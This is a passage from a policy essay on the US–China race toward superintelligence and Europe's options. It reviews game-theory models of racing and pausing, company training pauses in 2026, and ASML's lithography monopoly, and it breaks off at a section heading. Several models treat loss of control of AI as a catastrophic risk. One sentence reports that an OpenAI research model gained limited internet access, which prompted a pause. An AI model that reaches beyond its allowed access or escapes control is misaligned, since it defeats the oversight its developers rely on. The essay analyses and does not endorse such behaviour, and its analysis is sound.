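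Späth disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh, despite his subtitle, *The Race That Isn't One*. He thinks the United States and China are in a "genuinely first-past-the-post" race, in which coming second is a growing disadvantage. In his view, other countries are not in that race. They compete over the terms of their dependence, and can do most of what they want with open models, which he finds catch up with the closed frontier in three to six months. This is encouraging for Europe, but it weakens his claim about the superpowers. Many of the models that catch up are Chinese, and if a lead disappears within months, coming second should not be much of a disadvantage. Späth allows that open models could stop catching up if developers find a way to prevent rivals from training on their models' answers.

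American and Chinese companies are racing to build better models, and the two governments are competing over chips, markets and weapons. There is much less evidence that the two states are racing to superintelligence, particularly on the Chinese side. This conclusion is tentative because much of the case for it comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and people who have written with him or rely on his work, and because public documents would not reveal a secret Chinese programme. It could also stop being true. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that Washington already is.

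### Why nobody wants to stop first

The usual argument that nobody can stop alone is based on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states must each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how good each outcome is for each state, with higher numbers better. The figures for the prisoner's dilemma are illustrative, and those for the trust dilemma come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

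| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races, the other holds back | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 2, other 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, since each would gain by breaking the promise.

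But this depends on the payoff of 4, which assumes that a state's best outcome is to beat a rival who has held back. If winning might itself be a catastrophe, the best outcome may be that nobody races, and then the game is a trust dilemma. Each state does best to match its rival's choice, so it has to decide how far it trusts the other to hold back. With the figures in the table, holding back is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be better than even.

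Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence fits the trust dilemma, and they argue for this from their opponents' premises. People who want America to race say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be terrible. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of their country, so winning the race could end democracy at home, even if the aim was to protect it.

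Rendall and colleagues updated this kind of argument in October 2026. Two of their three dangers are familiar from the Cold War: America might lose the race, or the race might start a war. They point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength. AI might also raise fears, justified or not, that one side could soon find and destroy the other's nuclear submarines. The third danger is that AI escapes human control, which is more likely if each side cuts safety work to save time.

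They also challenge the best safety argument for racing, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. This works only if the leading country wants to do so, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. It also requires China not to respond as America extends its lead.

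These arguments show that racing is dangerous, but it can still be rational. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the American government regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build superintelligence. Whether racing is rational therefore depends heavily on the actual probabilities, or at least on the ones governments believe.

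### When self-interest favours a pause

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues published a model of how bad a loss of control must be before two selfish states prefer to pause. Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which is a disaster for both. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. The result depends on four things:

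- how far one state is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of losing control, *C*, as a multiple of what a safe win is worth;
- how uncertain it is who will win, or whether anyone can, *σ*.

Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and *r* the 15 per cent risk. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

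*C* > (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*))*q* − 1.

It will pause even though its rival is racing if

*C* > ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1)*q* − 1.

The next table gives both thresholds for a few cases. *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1 unless the first column states another value.

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
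| Equal rivals, smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning | Always | *C* above 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10 per cent chance of winning | *C* above 3.7 | *C* above 16.8 |

The equal rivals in the top row both race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, where each does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A government that thought losing control meant human extinction could easily put the ratio above 8.9, and it would then pause out of self-interest alone, even if its rival did not.

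When the rivals are unequal, the leader in the table pauses once *C* passes 1.0, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.7. Between those thresholds, the leader stops and the laggard tries to overtake it. People who oppose an American pause usually fear this outcome, and for these values the model's results support that fear.

The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Its evidence is not very strong. It includes a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone can show it is safe, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated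 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model leaves out domestic politics, including elections that reward short-term success, and the states in it choose only once. Its 15 per cent risk is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A third competitor would probably leave less room for a pause.

### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, two players are close to finishing AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. The leader pays a cost *I* and has a probability *π* of keeping the system under control. If it succeeds, it wins a prize *V*. If it fails, both players suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. When the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

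- leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines include the catastrophe, so it doesn't affect which position is better. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. Suppose deployment costs 1 and the chance of keeping control is 80 per cent. Each player then wants to go first if the prize exceeds 1.25. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, deploying is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 6.25. Between those two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger catastrophe widens this region without deterring either player. If the loss rises to 100, for example, the upper edge moves to 26.25 and the lower edge stays at 1.25.

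Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race because a country that doesn't launch can expect to survive, while a player that doesn't deploy suffers the same catastrophe from its rival's system. The pressure to deploy first grows if each player believes it is the more careful one, since going first then also seems to protect the world. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has argued that his company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

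The two models lead to different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, nobody loses control. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk, so waiting adds no safety. That may be a fair description of the last weeks of a close race, but not of a period in which neither side has the technology and either could still decide not to build it. Tan accepts that agreement could be stable if states made their choice before the race began, but studies what happens once it is under way.

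Whether a state can stop alone therefore depends on how close its rival is and how much it fears the consequences of winning. A state with a large lead can slow down, but two rivals who each believe the other is days away probably can't. Both models also assume that states judge the risk correctly. In either model, a government that thinks loss of control is science fiction will race.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could stop together

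An agreement to pause has to survive each side's suspicion that the other is cheating. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic that it can, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and because inspectors don't have to be perfect if both sides badly want the agreement to hold. They draw on arms control research, which suggests that treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. Otherwise a country has to reveal too many secrets to prove it is complying.

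They expected a superintelligence project to pass both tests. In 2026 this looks doubtful, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell models to banks and ministries, and they can use much of the same hardware for both. Rendall and colleagues point out that better algorithms may eventually let developers do without giant data centres. Tan adds that monitoring calms a race only while both sides are far from the finish. If inspectors report that the leader is close to it, the follower has a strong reason to deploy whatever it has.

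Tan proposes two remedies that would work together. Regulators could make a developer post a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. The rivals could also agree to share the prize. In the example above, where the catastrophe is a loss of 20, guaranteeing the loser about 44 per cent of the winnings would remove the reason to rush. No government has offered anything like this.

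Anton Leicht, who argues that short leads compound, expects no agreement to pause and thinks a pause would set the United States back more than China. The leader would give up progress it is confident of making, while the follower would gain time to build chips, study published work and catch up. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Beijing cares more about putting AI to work in factories than about superintelligence, China would be giving up something it wasn't trying very hard to get. That would make an agreement easier for Beijing to sign and harder for Washington.

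This seems to clash with Roussel and colleagues' result, in which the leader is more willing to pause than the laggard. But their model assumes that a joint pause preserves the lead, so that each side's chance of winning is the same whether both pause or both race. Leicht's objection is strong if a pause stops American training runs while China goes on building chip factories. It is weaker if the agreement also covers chips and data centres, though that would be harder to negotiate and to check.

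### What happened in 2026

The two governments did begin to talk. Transformer had reported that they were considering official discussions, and after a summit in September, according to Axios, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

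Neither government has announced a limit on the models that its companies may train, but the talks are still useful. A channel for incidents could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and states in a trust dilemma need practice in trusting each other. Cooperation can also start with measures that don't weaken either side's position. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so both could share safety methods in the same way, without a treaty.

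Companies went further than governments. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay.

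A leading developer can pause alone for a few weeks without an accident forcing it to, but a moratorium would need to last far longer, and the effect of such a short pause on the race may be tiny. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The global delay is so much shorter partly because competitors carry on and Anthropic's own smaller experiments continue.

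The estimate is a modelled guess and covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Six weeks of security work could make the next model safer even if those capabilities arrive almost on schedule. If the estimated effect is small mainly because others keep going, a pause that included them would do far more. What happened in the summer and autumn is therefore some evidence that a developer can stop alone, at least for weeks. Whether developers can stop together remains largely untested, because nobody has tried.

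### What the race hides about Europe

Some critics of Europe 2031 object more to its framing of AI as a race than to its forecast. A race compares countries on one measure and disregards anything that doesn't help them advance on it. Europe has a large and wealthy market, skilled workers, a strong industrial base, and better relations with Washington and Beijing than they have with each other, but a ranking of frontier models includes none of these strengths. The critics think the treatment of ASML, the one supplier that both rivals need, reveals the same assumption. ASML ends the story as something for Washington to seize, when it could have been Europe's strongest source of leverage.

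They also separate two questions that the story runs together, namely how powerful AI will become and whether the contest over it will have a single winner. Someone can expect AI to transform the world economy and still expect several strong developers, none of them able to dictate to everyone else. In their view, the scenario's conclusions follow only if four things hold:

- An economy without access to the newest model suffers devastating harm.
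- The next-best model is too weak to prevent this.
- AI stops short of a superintelligence so powerful that competition between countries no longer matters.
- All this is likely enough to justify reordering Europe's laws and economy.

The list is slightly too demanding. Losing access could hurt Europe badly without devastating it, and Europeans lost access in June 2026 for reasons largely unrelated to a race to superintelligence. Europe would have reason to reduce its dependence even if the race ended. But the critics are right that the scale of the response depends on these conditions. Public investment without peacetime precedent is justified only if most of them hold, but fewer need to hold to justify a modest reserve of computing power and a few good open models.

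The scenario answers that its subject is narrow on purpose, because Europe needs agency before it can do anything about the wider dangers. Its defenders add that a story meant to spur action shouldn't have to weigh every alternative.

The trouble with this answer is that the way Europe gains agency could affect the race before Europe uses its new influence for anything. If it built data centres with American AI companies, it might speed up development, make those companies richer and loosen its own rules to attract them. One possible reply is that Europe has little influence to lose at present, which is largely true of frontier development. But the paper still needs to show that its way of gaining influence would not make the race harder to stop.

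### Planning for a race that might stop

On the record so far, a binding agreement to halt frontier training in the next year or two looks unlikely. Europe can plan on that basis without assuming that the race is inevitable. The difference between unlikely and impossible matters most if the superpowers are in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever it expects of the other, so talk makes no difference. In a trust dilemma, the outcome depends on those expectations, and a European government that keeps saying nobody can stop makes each side slightly more certain that its rival won't. Europe may have little influence in Beijing or Washington, but it has no reason to use that influence to reinforce the expectation of a race.

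Assuming the race is inevitable also affects what Europe buys. Suppose the United States and China agreed next year to stop training more powerful models. European data centres could still run existing ones, and European experts who can test models would become more valuable because someone would have to check that both sides were complying. But an expensive contract for early access to each new American model would lose much of its value, and the government that signed it would have a reason to hope the agreement failed. A minister who thinks the race will probably continue can reasonably pay for some early access, but one who is certain of it will be tempted to make long commitments that Europe cannot undo.

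## Estimating what European capability does to the race

Building data centres, buying chips or founding a frontier laboratory would affect the race that Europe worries about. Critics say that a stronger Europe would speed the race up, while Davidson hopes that strong middle powers could slow it down. Both could be right about different measures, because European capability would affect the race in at least five ways, not all in the same direction.

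A measure can also have different effects on how soon dangerous AI arrives and on how much care the leading developer takes. For example, a chip shortage might delay an American superintelligence by a few months, but also narrow the American lead over China enough to frighten American developers into cutting safety work.

### Five effects

| Effect | When dangerous AI arrives | How careful the leader is |
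|---|---|---|
| Europe becomes a competitor near the front | Sooner | Less careful |
| Chips move from American to European owners | Slightly later | Less careful, if China is close behind |
| European customers and investors fund the leading companies | Sooner | Depends on how many rivals there are |
| European alarm spreads to other governments | Sooner, if they fear losing | Less careful, if they fear losing |
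| Europe withholds something developers need | Later | Depends on who goes without |

Critics usually have the new competitor in mind, and most of the formal models study that effect.

Factories can make only so many advanced chips in a given year, so a European purchase may leave an American company with fewer. This would shrink America's lead over China, though probably not by much at first. On Europe 2031's figures, America would lose only a sixteenth of its compute if Europe doubled its share and the whole increase came from America's. If the new European data centres ran American companies' models, those companies would lose nothing and the lead would barely change.

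They would, however, gain money. In his Forethought article, Davidson argues that selling to middle powers is in the companies' interest, since a bigger market means more customers and higher prices. He also suggests that middle powers invest "billions or trillions" in the leading developers once they go public, in return for guaranteed access. The developers could spend much of this money on faster progress. Serving European customers would offset some of that gain in speed, because a chip answering their questions cannot train the next model at the same time.

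Alarm affects the race through politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments that see AI as an arms race still profess support for responsible AI but delay or weaken any rule that might slow their own companies. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials might even accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. But people can also be alarmed about the technology itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, recount that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. A European campaign that warned of accidents might therefore slow the race, while one that warned of defeat, which is closer to what Europe 2031 does, would probably speed it up.

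Withholding supplies is the only one of the five whose main effect could be to slow the race, but its effect on safety depends on the target. Denying chips or equipment to China widens the American lead, while denying them to the United States narrows it. Davidson wants middle powers to be able to threaten to sell to China instead of the United States if Washington refuses them access. Carrying out this threat would slow the leader and help its rival. Davidson intends the threat as a way to obtain access, so it shouldn't count as a plan for slowing the race.

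### A simple model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model that shows why the gap between developers matters. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four ingredients:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws a random value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
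- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. When enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Information is what teams know. They may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Suppose everyone's capability is public, and the leader's exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the runner-up values that outcome at 1 − *e*. The runner-up therefore stays behind if

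(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses

*s* = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the risk is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe. The most capable team always wins this version of the race, so the danger comes entirely from the precautions it gives up to stay ahead.

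### Adding a third team

Now suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), which is a third with two teams and a quarter with three. When enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so adding a third team raises the average risk of disaster from 67 to 75 per cent.

With lower enmity, the leader can buy more safety with the same lead, but any lead larger than *e* is more than it needs. Averaging over all possible leads gives

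risk = 1 − [1 − (1 − *e*)^(*n*+1)] / [*e*(*n* + 1)].

When enmity is 0.5, this formula gives 42 per cent for two teams and 53 per cent for three. It is the formula in Armstrong and colleagues' paper with *µ* set to 1, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the same one. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to compare all three kinds of information.

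| What teams know | Enmity 1: two teams, then three | Enmity 0.5: two teams, then three |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50%, then 67% | 0%, then 33% |
| Only their own | 67%, then 75% | 56%, then 63% |
| Everyone's | 67%, then 75% | 42%, then 53% |

A third team raises the risk in every row, but under other assumptions it can lower it. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one.

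Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. When capabilities are public, three teams with enmity of 0.5 are safer than two with enmity of 1. A European entrant that made the rivals less hostile could therefore do more good than harm, though building another frontier laboratory seems unlikely to achieve this.

### Why the position of the entrant matters

These averages assume that the newcomer is as likely as anyone to be the best. Europe's models trail the frontier, so the assumption fits it poorly. When capabilities are public, the leader considers only the runner-up, so an entrant that everyone knows to be far behind has no effect on the race.

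The next table uses invented numbers to show how three of the five effects work. It sets American capability at 0.9, Chinese capability at 0.7 and enmity at 0.5.

| Change | Gap between the top two | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Europe enters at 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Europe enters at 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 80% |
| America loses 0.05 to a distant Europe | 0.15 | 0.3 | 70% |
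| America loses 0.05 to China | 0.10 | 0.2 | 80% |
| China loses 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| America and China each lose 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 60% |

Europe can increase the danger without becoming a serious competitor if the chips it buys would otherwise have gone to the leader. The last row shows no benefit from slowing both superpowers equally. This is a limitation of the model, which doesn't include calendar time and so leaves out the safety work researchers could do during a delay.

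This is a problem for people who want a European frontier laboratory as protection, because as the laboratory catches up, it becomes more useful to Europe but also more likely to make the leader cut precautions. If it stays far behind, it adds little to the race but gives Europe little protection against losing access to the newest American models.

However, the paper gives every team the same enmity, and a European laboratory might mind an American victory less than a Chinese laboratory would. If enmities differ, the same reasoning applies to each rival separately. In the table's example, China's position limits the leader's safety to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A European laboratory at 0.8 with enmity of 0.2 would limit it to 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. China's limit is stricter, so this European entrant would not change the leader's safety. But if Europe founded the laboratory because it expected Washington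 to cut it off, the laboratory's enmity would probably be higher than 0.2.

Sharing the winnings lowers enmity. Bova and colleagues study a clause under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If every firm values those causes as highly as its own profits, pledging half the winnings halves enmity. A reliable American promise of access might similarly reduce Europe's reason to compete, but it would not change China's enmity, which sets the limit on American safety in this example.

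### More laboratories, or a careful one

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, a laboratory that trails the leader could also have an accident, so a distant European entrant may not be as harmless as the table suggests.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that an accident at any laboratory can destroy the value of them all. Each laboratory chooses how much compute to spend on making its models more capable. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. It rises because, as the number of laboratories grows, each bears a smaller share of the risk that its own research creates and has more rivals from whom it could take the prize by arriving first.

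The direction of this result is more informative than the percentages, which are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted other parts of the model to it. The model also treats laboratories as identical, so a fourth one arrives with as much compute as each of the others, which a European newcomer would not have. The main calculation assumes that when all laboratories do the same level of research, the industry's total risk doesn't depend on how many there are. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of risk, laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

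*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer if there are few firms and more dangerous if there are many. The effect on safety reverses once there are so many firms that they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Money from European customers and investors could therefore make the leading companies both faster and safer, but only if the number of firms is still below that threshold.

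The same paper contains perhaps the best argument for a European frontier project. A government project that put safety before speed could make private competitors more cautious, according to the summary by UChicago Harris (2026). This works only if competitors believe the project will stay cautious and respond by slowing down.

Gan's results are less encouraging about how other laboratories would respond. If one of several equal laboratories slows down a little, the others follow only if the prize is large enough. With three laboratories, the prize must be worth more than three times what each laboratory is worth without it, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. A cautious newcomer would therefore find it harder to slow a crowded race than one between two or three companies.

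A European project might also find it hard to stay cautious while losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a racing game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback. Among 338 participants, players were more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind acted unsafely more often than those who were ahead. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, because it comes from an exploratory analysis conducted after the experiment had failed to support its main hypotheses. In the fullest statistical models, the effect of race position was significant only when the researchers also accounted for each player's first choice.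 The participants were also playing a simplified game, not running AI laboratories. Still, a European project that promised caution would need rules that held when its funders complained that it was losing.

More competition could also delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may wait to learn from a rival's experience of releasing AI first. It also finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are similar, so a European laboratory that copied American methods might be a worse addition than one that used different methods.

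### Races in which developers copy success

In evolutionary models, developers copy whoever is doing well instead of working out their own best move. Researchers use these models to calculate which behaviour spreads.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers either follow safety rules or ignore them to move faster at the risk of disaster. If the prize is close and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 per cent, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only above 78 per cent. Between these figures, developers copy the unsafe winners even though all would gain from safety. This range widens with more developers, because it becomes more likely that at least one ignores the rules and wins. If the prize is far away, developers may instead be too cautious for society's good.

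Those developers all compete on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead models races in which some developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. This inequality makes unsafe behaviour less common in most cases. A few well-connected developers that always follow the rules can also lead the rest to do so. In long races, one such developer among a thousand was usually enough.

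The influential developers in the simulations compete in many places at once and earn a lot from doing so, a description that fits Google much better than it would a new European laboratory. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of competitors, most of the benefit of inequality disappeared. A frontier with a handful of companies may also behave differently from a network of a thousand.

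### When rivals can see each other slow down

Developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, and states in Roussel and colleagues' model decide on a moratorium once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within the level that safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of safety knowledge.

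Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them, and *λ* a measure of how hazardous it is to race ahead of safety. There are three possibilities:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is worth the risk and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If *λ* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
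- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace can last, but permanent racing cannot.

In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With *λ* at 0.9, both firms would prefer the safe pace but could still end up racing.

In this model, the follower may develop at full speed without adding danger, because only the more advanced firm's capability matters. If safety is not too far behind, the leader may wait for the follower to catch up, and both then advance at the same pace as safety. This is nearly the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which a smaller gap makes the leader less careful. A narrow American lead over China would be dangerous if each side had to guess the other's next move, but less dangerous if each could see the other slow down and expected the slowdown to continue.

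Information also has opposite effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, because a leader cuts precautions when it learns that a rival is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a long delay before firms see each other's progress can undermine a safe pace, because one firm can secretly build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. Europe could train and pay for such evaluators without entering the race, provided the companies let them in.

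Paying for safety research could also help. If the hazard is the same however far firms go beyond safety, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs in the example, to 0.25 and 0.5. Firms facing a hazard of 0.4 could then sustain a safe pace, which they couldn't before. But the model treats the speed of safety research as fixed, so it doesn't show how much money raising it would take. The model also has only two firms, and a third might make restraint harder to sustain.

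### Customers, suppliers and regulators

Most of Europe's influence comes from its customers, suppliers and regulators, and race models leave out most of what they do. Armstrong and colleagues' model contains only the racing teams. Tan concedes that the real race may include private companies and smaller states as well as the two superpowers. In Gan's model, serving customers uses compute but the revenue doesn't affect what laboratories choose, so the model cannot show what happens when European sales pay for the next training run. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes customers, but it studies how one planner would divide a laboratory's compute, not how rivals would respond.

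None of these models contains a supplier like ASML that can choose whom to serve. Regulators appear only in simple forms. In Han and colleagues' model, for instance, an unsafe developer has some chance of being caught and losing that round's earnings.

The omission of regulators matters because a rule for everyone can do much more than one laboratory's restraint. In Gan's example with three laboratories, a common limit on research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent and lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. This suggests that Europe could do more good by helping to impose a common rule than by running a careful laboratory. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, and a European rule that slowed American companies but not Chinese ones would narrow the American lead. Europe could come closer to a common rule by attaching a condition to something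 that both American and Chinese developers need, if it could make both accept the condition.

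## Testing whether a supply-chain monopoly can be used

American and Chinese developers both run their models on chips made with ASML's machines. If Europe can attach conditions to anything in AI, these machines are the best candidate. The Netherlands bargained with Washington over them between 2022 and 2024, which provides some evidence of how much leverage the monopoly gives Europe.

### What the machines do

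A lithography machine prints circuits with light. The factory coats a silicon wafer with a chemical that hardens or softens where light strikes it. The machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and the factory washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon beneath them, and repeats the process for the next layer. Smaller features need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. Its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and make chips of the 5-nanometre generation and finer.

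Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* explains why nobody has copied ASML's EUV machines. To make the light, a laser hits a droplet of tin twice, heating it to 220,000 degrees Celsius, and repeats this 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Much of the skill needed to keep a machine running comes from experience, and ASML's engineers work beside the machines in customers' factories. Negele and colleagues recount that Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own EUV tools and failed. Canon has since tried to stamp circuits onto wafers instead, but the stamps wear out.

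The monopoly is weaker for DUV immersion machines. Nikon makes them too, and by late 2025 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was testing a less advanced Chinese DUV machine.

### American law inside a Dutch machine

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described "weaponised interdependence". Global networks of trade and finance tend to run through a few central points, and a government that controls one can monitor what passes through it or cut others off. To do this, they added, a government needs legal authority over the central point and institutions able to use it. Two governments have such authority over ASML.

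American authority over foreign-made goods rests on two rules. Under the de minimis rule, a product made abroad falls under US export law if American content exceeds a set share of it. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods with no American parts if their maker used American technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. The US government can then require a licence for the sale of a machine from Veldhoven to Shanghai. A company that ignores the rule risks fines, the seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology.

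ASML could hardly avoid either rule. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which funded early research on the technology. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary in San Jose develops tools for finding defects. The chips inside the machines also come from American companies that use American design software.

ASML's customers are also mostly outside Europe. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. In 2025, less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). If other markets closed, European chipmakers could not keep ASML in business.

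### The talks of 2022 to 2024

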